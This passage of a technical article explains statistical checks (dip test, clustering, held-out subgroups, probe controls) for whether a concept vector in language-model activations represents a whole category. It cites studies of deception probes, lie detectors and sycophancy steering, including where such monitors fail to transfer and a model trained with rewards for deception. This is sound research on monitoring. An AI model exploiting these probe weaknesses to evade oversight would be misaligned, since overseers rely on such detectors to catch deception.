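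$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\delta_i, v).$$

Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering and −0.78 with the share of answers that moved the wrong way. Average agreement was 0.48 for the six behaviours easiest to steer and 0.19 for the six hardest.

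The result holds in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from three families on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. In each model, they compared agreement with the strength of steering across all combinations of dataset and layer, and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better, at 0.69 to 0.82. It divides the squared length of the vector by the total variance within the two classes:

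$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)}.$$

These correlations may be partly mechanical. When differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average is short. Braun's thesis reports that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviours and more than four times as long for the hardest. Since neither study rescaled the vectors to a common length, the intervention was also weaker for the hard behaviours. This could explain some of the correlation with the size of the effect, but it is less likely to explain why some answers moved the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that in most models the signal-to-noise ratio predicted steering better than its numerator alone, so the vector's length probably doesn't fully explain the correlations.

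They also built artificial activations from a known concept direction and random background features, and varied how the features overlapped. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. This supports interpreting agreement as a measure of how well the average recovers a direction when one exists, as it did in every artificial dataset.

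High agreement between the differences can come from something other than the concept. The thesis compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, one of which put an instruction before each question to show the behaviour or avoid it. With these prompts, the differences agreed so well that, for most behaviours, a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all the pairs. But for the six hardest behaviours, steering with vectors from these prompts still moved 43% of answers the wrong way. Every pair within a behaviour contained the same two instructions, so the differences may have agreed partly because of the instructions' wording.

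Agreement between the individual differences and their average can be low because of how the researcher pairs the examples, even when the average represents the category well. Shuffling the partners leaves the average difference unchanged but adds unrelated variation to each individual difference. A small sample inflates agreement, because each difference contributes to the average it is compared with. Even unrelated differences of equal length have an average cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their mean, which is 0.06 for 250 examples and 0.2 for 25. Comparing each difference with the average of the others avoids this inflation.

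### Two categories with an average cosine of 0.25

Low agreement between the differences doesn't show whether a category has several directions or one noisy one. Suppose the differences form four equally large, tight clusters whose directions are at right angles. Two differences chosen at random have a cosine of 1 if they come from the same cluster, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the average cosine is 0.25.

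Now suppose that there is a single direction $u$ of length 1, and that each difference is $u$ plus independent noise with a squared length of 3. In high dimensions, the noise in one difference is nearly perpendicular to $u$ and to the noise in another, so

$$\cos(\delta_i,\delta_j) \approx \frac{\|u\|^2}{\|u\|^2 + 3} = 0.25.$$

A histogram of the pairwise cosines distinguishes the two cases, even though the average cosine is the same. With round noise in 4,096 dimensions, nearly all the cosines lie between 0.22 and 0.28, whereas the four clusters give only values near 0 and 1.

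A histogram of each difference's cosine with the steering vector would not distinguish the four-cluster case from the noisy case, because every difference has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ with the average in both. In general, if the differences have equal lengths, their average cosine with the vector is roughly the square root of their average cosine with one another. By that conversion, the six easiest behaviours had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.23, which either kind of category could have produced.

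The thesis also plots the lengths of the differences, which have a single peak for every behaviour, and concludes that distributions with several peaks don't make steering unreliable. That conclusion is sound for the lengths, but the differences could still form several clusters that point in different directions, because differences in separate clusters can have the same length.

Small subgroups are easy to overlook in the histogram. If 10% of the examples have a direction perpendicular to the others, both examples come from the majority in 81% of pairs and from the minority in only 1%, while the other 18% are mixed. Calculating each example's average cosine with all the others also helps. With tight clusters, this average is about 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, and a researcher can read the examples with the lowest averages.

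The histogram can also split for reasons unrelated to the concept. In multiple-choice data, the intended answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. If the difference between the letters adds a vector $w$ to half of the pairs and $-w$ to the rest, and $w$ is perpendicular to the concept's direction $c$, the pairwise cosines are

$$1 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\|c\|^2 - \|w\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|w\|^2}.$$

If $w$ is twice as long as $c$, the second value is −0.6. A similar effect may have influenced one of the hardest behaviours in the thesis, where vectors from small random subsets of the pairs had an average cosine of 0.19 with the full vector and a standard deviation of 0.65. Noise spread over thousands of dimensions would make these cosines nearly constant. The wide spread suggests that the differences vary mostly along one or a few directions, such as the one from "No" to "Yes". Plotting the pairs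 for each answer separately would show whether the answer causes the spread.

Noise can also hide real clusters. If the noise varies in only 50 dimensions instead of 4,096, the standard deviation of the cosines in the single-direction example rises from about 0.015 to 0.14, and otherwise distinct peaks start to merge.

### Projections and the dip test

The next step is to project the activations onto a line and look at the distribution of scores. The obvious line is the concept direction. Braun's thesis measures how well members and non-members separate on it with the discriminability index

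$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average scores of the two classes and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. A $d'$ of 3 means that the averages are three typical standard deviations apart. The link between this separation and reliable steering, mentioned earlier, was statistically significant across the 36 behaviours. Agreement and $d'$ are closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

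The index can also help to choose a layer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested it with five behaviours and three models. In multiple-choice questions, choosing the best of the three layers with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 97% of the improvement achieved by searching 22 layers. An answer's position on the line showed almost perfectly whether it exhibited the behaviour for the three behaviours with a $d'$ of roughly 5 to 10, but was little better than chance for the two with a $d'$ of 1.7 to 2.5. With open-ended answers, choosing layers this way still mostly worked, but judging individual answers by their position did not work consistently.

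$d'$ compares members with non-members and does not measure gaps within either class, so it can be high even when the members form separate subgroups. In the earlier case of two perpendicular subgroups sampled 90–10, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, $d'$ is 3.1, although the smaller subgroup scores barely higher than the non-members.

It can also be high when there is nothing to find. Draw two independent samples of $n$ activations from the same standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Their averages will differ by chance, and projecting the samples onto that chance difference gives

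$$d' \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}},$$

which is 5.7 for 4,096 dimensions and 250 examples per class. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions. With 50 equally important ones, the figure would be 0.6. But the only safe course is to compute the direction from one part of the data and $d'$ from another. The thesis computed both from the same activations. The same caution applies to its finding that linear classifiers separated the two classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface can nearly always separate the classes perfectly, whatever their labels.

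To look for gaps within the category, a researcher needs to score only its members, but along more than one direction. Two equally large subgroups with perpendicular directions get the same score on the average of those directions, so the scores along the concept direction form one peak. The gap lies along the line between the subgroups. It is most likely to show up along the principal components of the members' activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most after subtracting their centroid.

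A histogram's appearance depends on the width of its bars, so it is better to use a formal test as well. Hartigan's dip test, which the statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, asks how far the scores are from any distribution with a single peak. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of examples with a score of at most $x$. The dip is

$$D = \min_{G}\,\max_x\,|F_n(x) - G(x)|,$$

where $G$ ranges over all cumulative distributions with one peak. The test doesn't assume a bell curve, so a skewed category with one peak should pass. To judge significance, the researcher compares the dip with those of evenly spread random scores, which are an especially hard case among distributions with one peak. At the 5% level, the threshold is roughly $0.5/\sqrt{n}$.

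If the other examples have a single peak, a subgroup that makes up a share $p$ of the examples cannot raise the underlying dip above $p/2$, however far away it is. The test can therefore detect the subgroup only if it makes up at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ examples, or 10% with 100 examples and 5% with 400. The test also misses subgroups that are too close together to produce two peaks.

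Other gaps go unnoticed because they don't lie along any of the main axes. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, with standard deviation $s$, a gap of size $\Delta$ between subgroups with shares $p$ and $1-p$ shows up on the first axis only if

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^2 > s^2\sqrt{d/n}.$$

This limit comes from random matrix theory. With 250 examples in 4,096 dimensions, equal subgroups must be at least 4.0 standard deviations apart, and subgroups with a 90–10 split at least 6.7. Larger sources of variation, such as text length, can also move the gap to a later axis.

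Testing more axes helps to find such gaps but makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the level by the number of tests corrects for this. As with $d'$, the researcher should find the axes with one half of the examples and run the test on the other half. Using separate halves matters most when searching for the line with the deepest gap, because when there are more dimensions than examples, some line separates the sample into any two chosen groups.

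A ring with no gap can also fail the test. If points lie evenly around a circle, their scores on any line through it are most concentrated at the two ends. The dip is about 0.06, which is above the threshold for 100 examples. Plotting the first two axes against each other would show the ring.

### Clusters that survive comparison with a single cloud

Some categories have more than two clusters, or clusters that no single axis separates. A clustering algorithm can search for them in several dimensions but, as with MAST, getting the requested number of clusters is only weak evidence that the category has that many.

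A clustering algorithm will split even a normal distribution into clusters that look convincing. Dividing the distribution at the middle reduces the within-cluster variance by 64% and gives a $d'$ of 2.6 between the halves. Neither figure is evidence of a gap, because the algorithm places the boundary to make the halves differ.

A better approach is to fit models with one, two, three and more clusters and ask whether each extra cluster earns its place. Gaussian mixture models, which describe each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud, allow this comparison. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a model for making the data more probable and penalises it for its parameters:

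$$\mathrm{BIC} = m\ln n - 2\ln L.$$

Here $m$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The researcher chooses the model with the lowest value. In 4,096 dimensions, one cluster with its own unrestricted shape has about 8.4 million parameters, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples. The researcher can instead keep only the first ten axes and give all the clusters a common shape. Each extra cluster then adds 11 parameters, ten for its centre and one for its share of the examples. With 400 examples, an extra cluster lowers the value only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $\tfrac{11}{2}\ln 400 \approx 33$.

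BIC selects the number of Gaussians that best describes the data, which may differ from the number of subgroups. It often selects two for a single skewed cluster and several for a ring. The researcher should therefore generate many artificial datasets from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, run the whole procedure on each, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data. This shows whether elongation alone could explain the clusters. To rule out skewness as well, the researcher can run the dip test on held-out examples projected onto the line between two cluster centres.

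Real clusters should also reappear in new samples. A researcher can cluster two random halves of the data separately, assign all the examples to the clusters from each half, and compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. For a single round cloud, the index will be low because no cut fits much better than the others. But the algorithm will cut a single elongated cloud across the middle nearly every time, so the index will be high even though the cloud contains no real clusters. The researcher should therefore also compare the index for the real data with the index for the artificial data.

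Clustering is most likely to miss small subgroups. A subgroup with 5% of 250 examples has 12 or 13 members, so each half contains only about six, and the algorithm may merge them with a larger cluster. Restricting the analysis to ten axes can also remove the dimension in which a subgroup differs. If a subgroup matters for safety, it is better to label its members and examine them directly than to rely on an algorithm to find it.

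### Distance to the centroid and to the neighbours

If a centroid lies in an empty region, it seems natural that members should be nearer to one another than to the centroid. In high dimensions, this is a very weak check. Suppose a category consists of several round clusters of radius $r$, meaning that members lie about $r$ from the centre of their own cluster, and let $m$ be the distance from that centre to the centroid of the whole category. Then a typical member's distances are

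$$\text{to the centroid: } \sqrt{r^2 + m^2}, \qquad \text{to another member of its cluster: } \sqrt{2}\,r.$$

The other member is nearer only if $m > r$. For standard Gaussian clusters in 4,096 dimensions, the radius $r$ is 64, so two equally large clusters would have to be 128 standard deviations apart. Along the line between them, a gap appears at a separation of 2 standard deviations, so the check misses clusters that are between 2 and 128 standard deviations apart. Using only the nearest neighbour makes little difference, because distances in high dimensions vary so little. With 250 examples in a cluster, a typical member's nearest neighbour is still about 88 away.

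In low dimensions, the opposite happens. Among 250 examples from a single bell-shaped cloud that varies in only two dimensions, a typical example is about 1.2 from the centroid but only about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. This gap doesn't indicate a problem with the centroid, since the cloud is densest there.

The relevant measure is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the points really vary, regardless of how many numbers the network uses to store them. The Two-NN method estimates it by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. A low intrinsic dimension is not a problem in itself. Bhattarai and Alhanai applied this method to the differences between paired activations and found that intrinsic dimension correlated only weakly with the strength of steering, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39.

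As with clustering, the results can be compared with those from a single artificial cloud with the same covariance. If the real members are much closer to their neighbours, relative to their distance from the centroid, than the artificial points are, the category has some structure that a single cloud lacks. The check is most useful for rings and other curves, which clustering tends to split arbitrarily. It should come last because it can't distinguish a ring from a set of clusters on its own, and passing it means very little.

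### A worked case

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for "desperate" and has 400 stories about desperate characters, plus calm stories about the same situations. Unknown to the researcher, the network represents desperation in two ways, one for the 300 stories about money and another for the 100 about illness. In this invented example, activations vary in 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The calm stories form one cluster around the origin. The money stories are centred 8 units along one axis and the illness stories 8 units along another.

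| | Money | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the other desperate stories | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Average score on the concept direction | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Typical distance to the centroid | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| Typical distance to a story of the same kind | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The researcher subtracts the centroid of the calm stories from each desperate story and compares the results with one another and with their average. The histogram of pairwise cosines has two peaks, with about 62% of pairs around 0.39 and the other 38% around 0. The averages do not show this split. Agreement with the average result is 0.49, about the same as for the easiest behaviours in Braun's study, which makes the vector look fine. The average pairwise cosine is 0.24, which would also be consistent with a single noisy direction. The stories with the lowest average cosines are mostly about illness.

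On the concept direction, $d'$ is 3.4, which again looks good. The two kinds of story are 5 standard deviations apart, but the dip is just 0.03 because only a quarter of the stories are about illness. With 200 held-out stories, the threshold is about 0.035, so a researcher who tested only this direction could easily miss the gap. On the first axis of within-class variation, the two kinds are 11 standard deviations apart and the dip is 0.07, well above the threshold.

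For the clustering, the researcher keeps the first ten axes. Going from one cluster to two raises the log-likelihood by about 420, far more than the 33 that BIC requires, and a third cluster adds almost nothing. In artificial data drawn from a single cloud with the same covariance, a second cluster doesn't improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. The two clusters are also almost perfectly stable when the researcher repeats the clustering on halves of the data. This stability is weak evidence on its own, because clusterings of halves of the artificial data also agree on more than nine stories in ten.

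Comparing distances does not reveal the two clusters. A story of either kind is typically closer to the centroid than to other stories of its kind, because the cluster centres are only 2.8 and 8.5 from the centroid, while each cluster has a radius of 10. An illness story's nearest neighbour, at a distance of about 12, is slightly closer than the centroid, but this can also happen at the ends of a single elongated cloud.

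Three of the four checks indicate two groups, and reading the stories shows that one is about money and the other about illness. The network may represent desperation differently in the two situations, or it may simply represent money and illness differently. Running the same checks on the calm stories helps to distinguish these possibilities. If the calm stories also split into money and illness, the topic is probably responsible. Here they form a single cluster, so the difference appears only when the character is desperate. One average for "desperate" would therefore mostly describe desperation about money.

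## Checks by subgroup, context and intervention

The geometry of the activations for the "desperate" stories cannot show whether the difference between the two clusters affects the model's output, because later layers could use the same activations in different ways. Suppose a later layer adds the values along the money and illness axes, and a higher sum makes the model more likely to suggest a reckless plan. Both kinds of desperation then have the same effect, even though their activations form two clusters. If the later layer instead uses only the money axis, desperation about illness has no effect on the plan.

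Clusters can also come from topic or wording. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for signs in a language model's activations that its answer was correct. On a two-dimensional map, the activations clustered mainly by task, such as biology questions or arithmetic, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was much smaller than the difference between tasks. If a researcher had clustered only the correct answers, the clusters would probably have matched the tasks.

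Finding no clusters also doesn't show that the average represents the whole class. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variables, so clustering their activations may not separate the images on which such variables cause errors. Members of a single cluster can also affect the output in opposite ways if their effect depends on other parts of the text. In the conversation about chakras, for example, the direction for "yes" pushed the model towards "no".

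### Subgroups written down in advance

Before looking at any activations, a researcher should list the subgroups that could matter and label the examples accordingly. For harmful requests, the list might include malware, poisons and harassment, each with blunt and polite versions. Making the list first prevents the researcher from choosing whichever division makes the vector look good.

Medical imaging shows why checking subgroups is worth the effort. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term hidden stratification for classes that contain unrecognised subsets. They labelled hip fractures by subtype in the test images of a network with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.994. The network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

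A list of subgroups includes only those its author thinks of, so a radiologist also reviewed the errors of a network that detects collapsed lungs. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung images, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated.

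Clustering the activations would have helped in this case. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and 17% of those in a cluster with many. But the same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The network's AUC there was 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 overall, yet the disease was about equally rare in the two clusters (12% and 8%).

Later work has had more success with clustering. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divided medical images into 15 groups using a separate network's features and the tested network's predictions. On chest X-rays, the tested network's accuracy was below 60% in some groups and around 90% in most. Dividing patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal such weak groups.

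In one group of 738 skin lesion images, the network's accuracy was only 5%. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all of the roughly 700 errors must have been benign lesions classified as malignant. The clustering used the network's predictions, so it may have grouped these images partly because the network classified them as malignant, and they may have little else in common.

### The worst subgroup beside the average

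The researcher should then report the score and size of every subgroup, or at least of the worst one, next to the average. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard deception probe on ten datasets and found a mediocre average AUC of 0.689, but the individual results ranged from 0.984 (nearly perfect) to 0.374 (worse than guessing).

The worst of many small subgroups will look bad by chance. If a detector is 90% accurate in each of ten subgroups, and each has 20 test examples, the lowest observed accuracy will typically be about 80%. Testing the worst subgroup again on new examples shows whether the weakness is real. If it is real and the subgroups are labelled, the researcher can fit a classifier that minimises the highest subgroup error. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard method for this.

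### Fitting without one subgroup

A direction can score well on every subgroup because the examples used to fit it included all of them. To test whether it would work on a new subgroup, the researcher leaves out one subgroup and its matching counterexamples, then uses the rest to fit the direction and choose the layer and cutoff. They test the direction on the omitted subgroup and repeat the procedure for each of the others. To find out what score was achievable, they also fit a direction to part of the omitted subgroup and test it on the remainder.

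Ordinary test sets don't answer this question, because their examples come from the same sources as the training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier of malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when each test set was a whole dataset left out of training. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined whether models represent "politically sensitive" as a general concept, using six topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Training accuracy was 100% for every topic in every layer. With Tibet left out of training, accuracy on Tibet prompts was 62.5% in some layers of Qwen3-8B, but this is five correct out of only eight prompts.

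Probes for truth transfer well between some subgroups and badly between others. Using seven datasets of questions, Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but performance dropped substantially whenever they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. Even when they used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the probes from the other six datasets, it did not match a probe trained on the seventh.

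*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for true and false statements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. These probes failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user (AUC of about 0.55), and when the user had asked for dishonest statements, so that telling the truth went against the request. But a single probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them.

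A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that the subgroups have no direction in common. Two directions can be nearly opposite and still share a component that pooling recovers, as in the earlier model of honest and lying answers.

Collecting more examples of the same kind is unlikely to help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four language models instructed to lie. The average AUC was 0.99 for lies of this kind and 0.67 for other kinds. For one type of lie, in which a model departs from its usual answer in scenarios about potential harm, detectors for two of the models were no better than chance. Adding training examples reduced average performance on other kinds of lies by 0.015 to 0.028.

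A direction can also pass the test by tracking something other than the concept, because leaving out a subgroup cannot reveal a cue that every subgroup shares. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception probe that transferred perfectly between topics in a small model, but notes that the probe may have learned the template that the examples shared. Training a simple classifier on surface features such as length can help detect such cues. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), six such features identified hallucinated answers in one well-known dataset with an AUC of 0.973, partly because those answers were much longer. If a classifier like this does as well as the concept vector, passing the test is only weak evidence that the vector represents the concept.

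### Reweighting the subgroups

Another check is to change each subgroup's share of the examples and measure how far the direction turns. Without collecting new activations, the researcher can average the subgroups' centroids under several sets of weights, subtract the non-members' centroid from each average, and take the cosine between the resulting directions. If two subgroups have perpendicular directions of equal length, the direction from a 90–10 split has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction from equal weights and 0.22 with the direction from a 10–90 split. If the subgroups' directions instead have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the cosine between the 90–10 and 10–90 results is 0.87. The researcher should reweight the counterexamples in the same way.

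Some turning is due to noise, especially when a small subgroup gets a large weight. Dividing the examples into random groups of the same sizes and repeating the calculation shows how much turning to expect from noise alone.

A large turn may still make no difference to detection, because ordinary cosine similarity counts dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues used a version that takes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations into account:

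$$\cos_\Sigma(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A^\top \Sigma\, v_B}{\sqrt{v_A^\top \Sigma\, v_A}\,\sqrt{v_B^\top \Sigma\, v_B}}.$$

The adjusted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the test examples. For instance, the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second, with no correlation between them, the scores have a correlation of 0.999. In experiments, the adjusted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. But computing the adjusted cosine required a probe already trained on the target dataset, so it is more useful for explaining a failed transfer than for predicting one.

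### Refitting in a second context

A researcher can check whether a direction depends on its context by collecting members and non-members in a second context and fitting a new direction there. They test both directions in both contexts, then fit a third to the pooled examples. If each direction works only in its own context but the pooled one works in both, the separate fits probably included something specific to their contexts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a case in a model trained with rewards for deception. A truth probe fitted in one context failed in another, but a probe fitted to a mixture of contexts worked perfectly on the same activations.

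The second context has to differ from the first in a way that can affect the result. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes by having a model state facts under honest and dishonest instructions. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. A researcher who changed only the facts could easily conclude that a fragile direction was robust.

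von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could separate these answers just by detecting which character the prompt described. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt, and many of the eight existing probes they tested failed.

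They then tested what the probes were detecting by using cases where truth conflicted with other properties. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed. In others, the false answer was more likely given the preceding text, or matched the character's beliefs. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. Someone who wants a probe to track a character's sincere beliefs would interpret some of these failures differently.

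### Steering each subgroup

A direction that detects every subgroup may not change the model's behaviour in all of them. To test this, the researcher can build one steering vector from each subgroup and another from the pooled examples, scale them to the same length, and add each to the model's activations on new examples from every subgroup. The results should show the effect on each subgroup separately, with a random vector for comparison.

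In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether one mechanism makes language models sycophantic. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a correct claim, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, so agreement looks like one category early on and two later. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

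Steering also seemed to separate the behaviours. Averaged over layers, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the other two by at most 1.0. The vector for praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the other behaviours by at most 0.4.

But the experiment's design partly produced this separation between the two kinds of agreement. The researchers used only questions the model could answer, so before steering it agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the false ones. They then steered it to increase sycophantic agreement and to reduce genuine agreement. A single direction for agreement would have produced the same pattern, because genuine agreement couldn't rise and sycophantic agreement could barely fall.

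Two other results are better evidence. Steering remained selective after the researchers removed from each vector everything it shared with the other two behaviours. If there were only one direction, this would have left nothing useful. They also used harder questions, on which the model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. On these questions, the vector for sycophantic agreement affected its target 4.5 times as much as it affected the other behaviours, and the vector for genuine agreement 2.9 times as much.

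Earlier researchers had successfully steered "sycophancy" with one pooled vector. Sycophancy could still involve separate mechanisms, since an average of several directions overlaps with each of them. But subtracting such a vector could also make a model less willing to agree with users who are right.

Whether a concept needs splitting can differ between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to a user's factual error with adopting a user's opinion. They found one largely shared direction in Gemma-3-12B and two fairly distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B:

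| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on factual, tested on opinion (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinion, tested on factual (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Probe trained on both, tested on factual (AUC) | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on both, tested on opinion (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Llama, the pooled probe detected both kinds of sycophancy well, but the pooled steering vector was less effective than separate ones. At best, the pooled vector reduced the rate of factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%, compared with 9% and 7% for separate vectors. Part of this gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one, which gives more combinations to try.

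Ying and colleagues also found that broader detection did not lead to better steering. A direction that detected every kind of truth slightly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while directions specific to one kind slightly increased it. However, the test used only factual questions, which may favour directions fitted to facts.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

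If no linear direction works, a nonlinear probe can show whether the information is present in another form. For the striped animals in the plane, every linear detector fails, but a small neural network can classify all four species correctly. Such a difference in accuracy suggests that describing the members may take more than one centre.

The objection is that a flexible probe can learn a category that the network does not use. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as

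$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe got 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's high tagging accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech.

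For the striped animals, the corresponding control is to label two randomly chosen species "striped". The nonlinear probe would learn any such pair perfectly, so its selectivity would be zero. The probe's success shows that the network distinguishes the four species, which was already clear, but not that the network represents stripes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe's ability to memorise. Random tags still depend on word identity, which the representation may make easy to read. Low selectivity can therefore result from a rich representation or from an overly flexible probe.

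A control is more informative when it tests for the suspected confusion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the effect of position but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, with an average gap in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Researchers testing concept vectors could similarly shuffle the labels within each subgroup.

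A more flexible probe doesn't necessarily do better on new subgroups. Azizian and colleagues trained 16 small neural networks, and a mechanism that chose between them for each input, on six of their seven tasks. On the seventh, this combination did no better than a linear probe.

### From results to actions

Problems with the examples can produce any of the other patterns in the table, so a researcher should rule them out first. A researcher may also need different actions for different uses of the same concept, such as one pooled direction for detection and several for steering.

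| Pattern of results | Action |
|---|---|
| A classifier that sees only surface features does as well as the vector, a subgroup has too few examples to test, or members and non-members come from different contexts | Collect better examples: balance topics and templates, and add the missing cases |
| The direction works on subgroups left out of the fit, turns little when their weights change, and steers them all the same way | Keep the centroid |
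| The direction fails on a subgroup left out of the fit, but a pooled direction detects every subgroup | Keep one direction for detection, include every known subgroup in the fit, and test steering separately |
| The direction works in some subgroups or contexts and fails in others that the intended use does not involve | Restrict its scope: name those subgroups or contexts in the label, and do not use it elsewhere |
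| Each subgroup's own direction works on that subgroup, but transfer is poor and separate vectors steer better than the pooled one | Split the concept and report each part separately |
| No linear direction works even within a subgroup, but a nonlinear probe clearly outperforms a matched control | Change the representation: try another layer or token position, or a model with several centres |

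## Representing a category with more than one centre

If one centroid misrepresents a category, a researcher can use several. With the invented "desperate" stories, they could average the stories about money and the stories about illness separately, then score a new story by the nearer centroid. Researchers have also tried replacing the centroid with a region, a distribution over vectors, a filter or a curved path. Some of these can represent separate clusters, while others only help with a category that is stretched or curved.

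### Regions without a centre

Concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, have no centre at all. They start from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. For a concept with $N$ positive examples $p_n$ and $N$ negative examples $q_n$, the concept density at an activation $a$ is

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(a, p_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(a, q_n).$$

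Each half has the same form as similarity in an exemplar model. With the exponential similarity used earlier, tigers and zebras have a density of 0.51 − 0.14 = 0.37, and lions and cows have −0.37, even though the two classes have the same centroid.

Computing the density means comparing every new activation with every stored example. To reduce this work, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which keeps only the examples that determine the boundary. It assigns an activation to the concept's region if

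$$\sum_{i} \beta_i\, y_i\, \kappa(a, a_i) + b > 0,$$

where the sum runs over the examples it kept, $y_i$ is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and the weights $\beta_i$ and the constant $b$ come from training.

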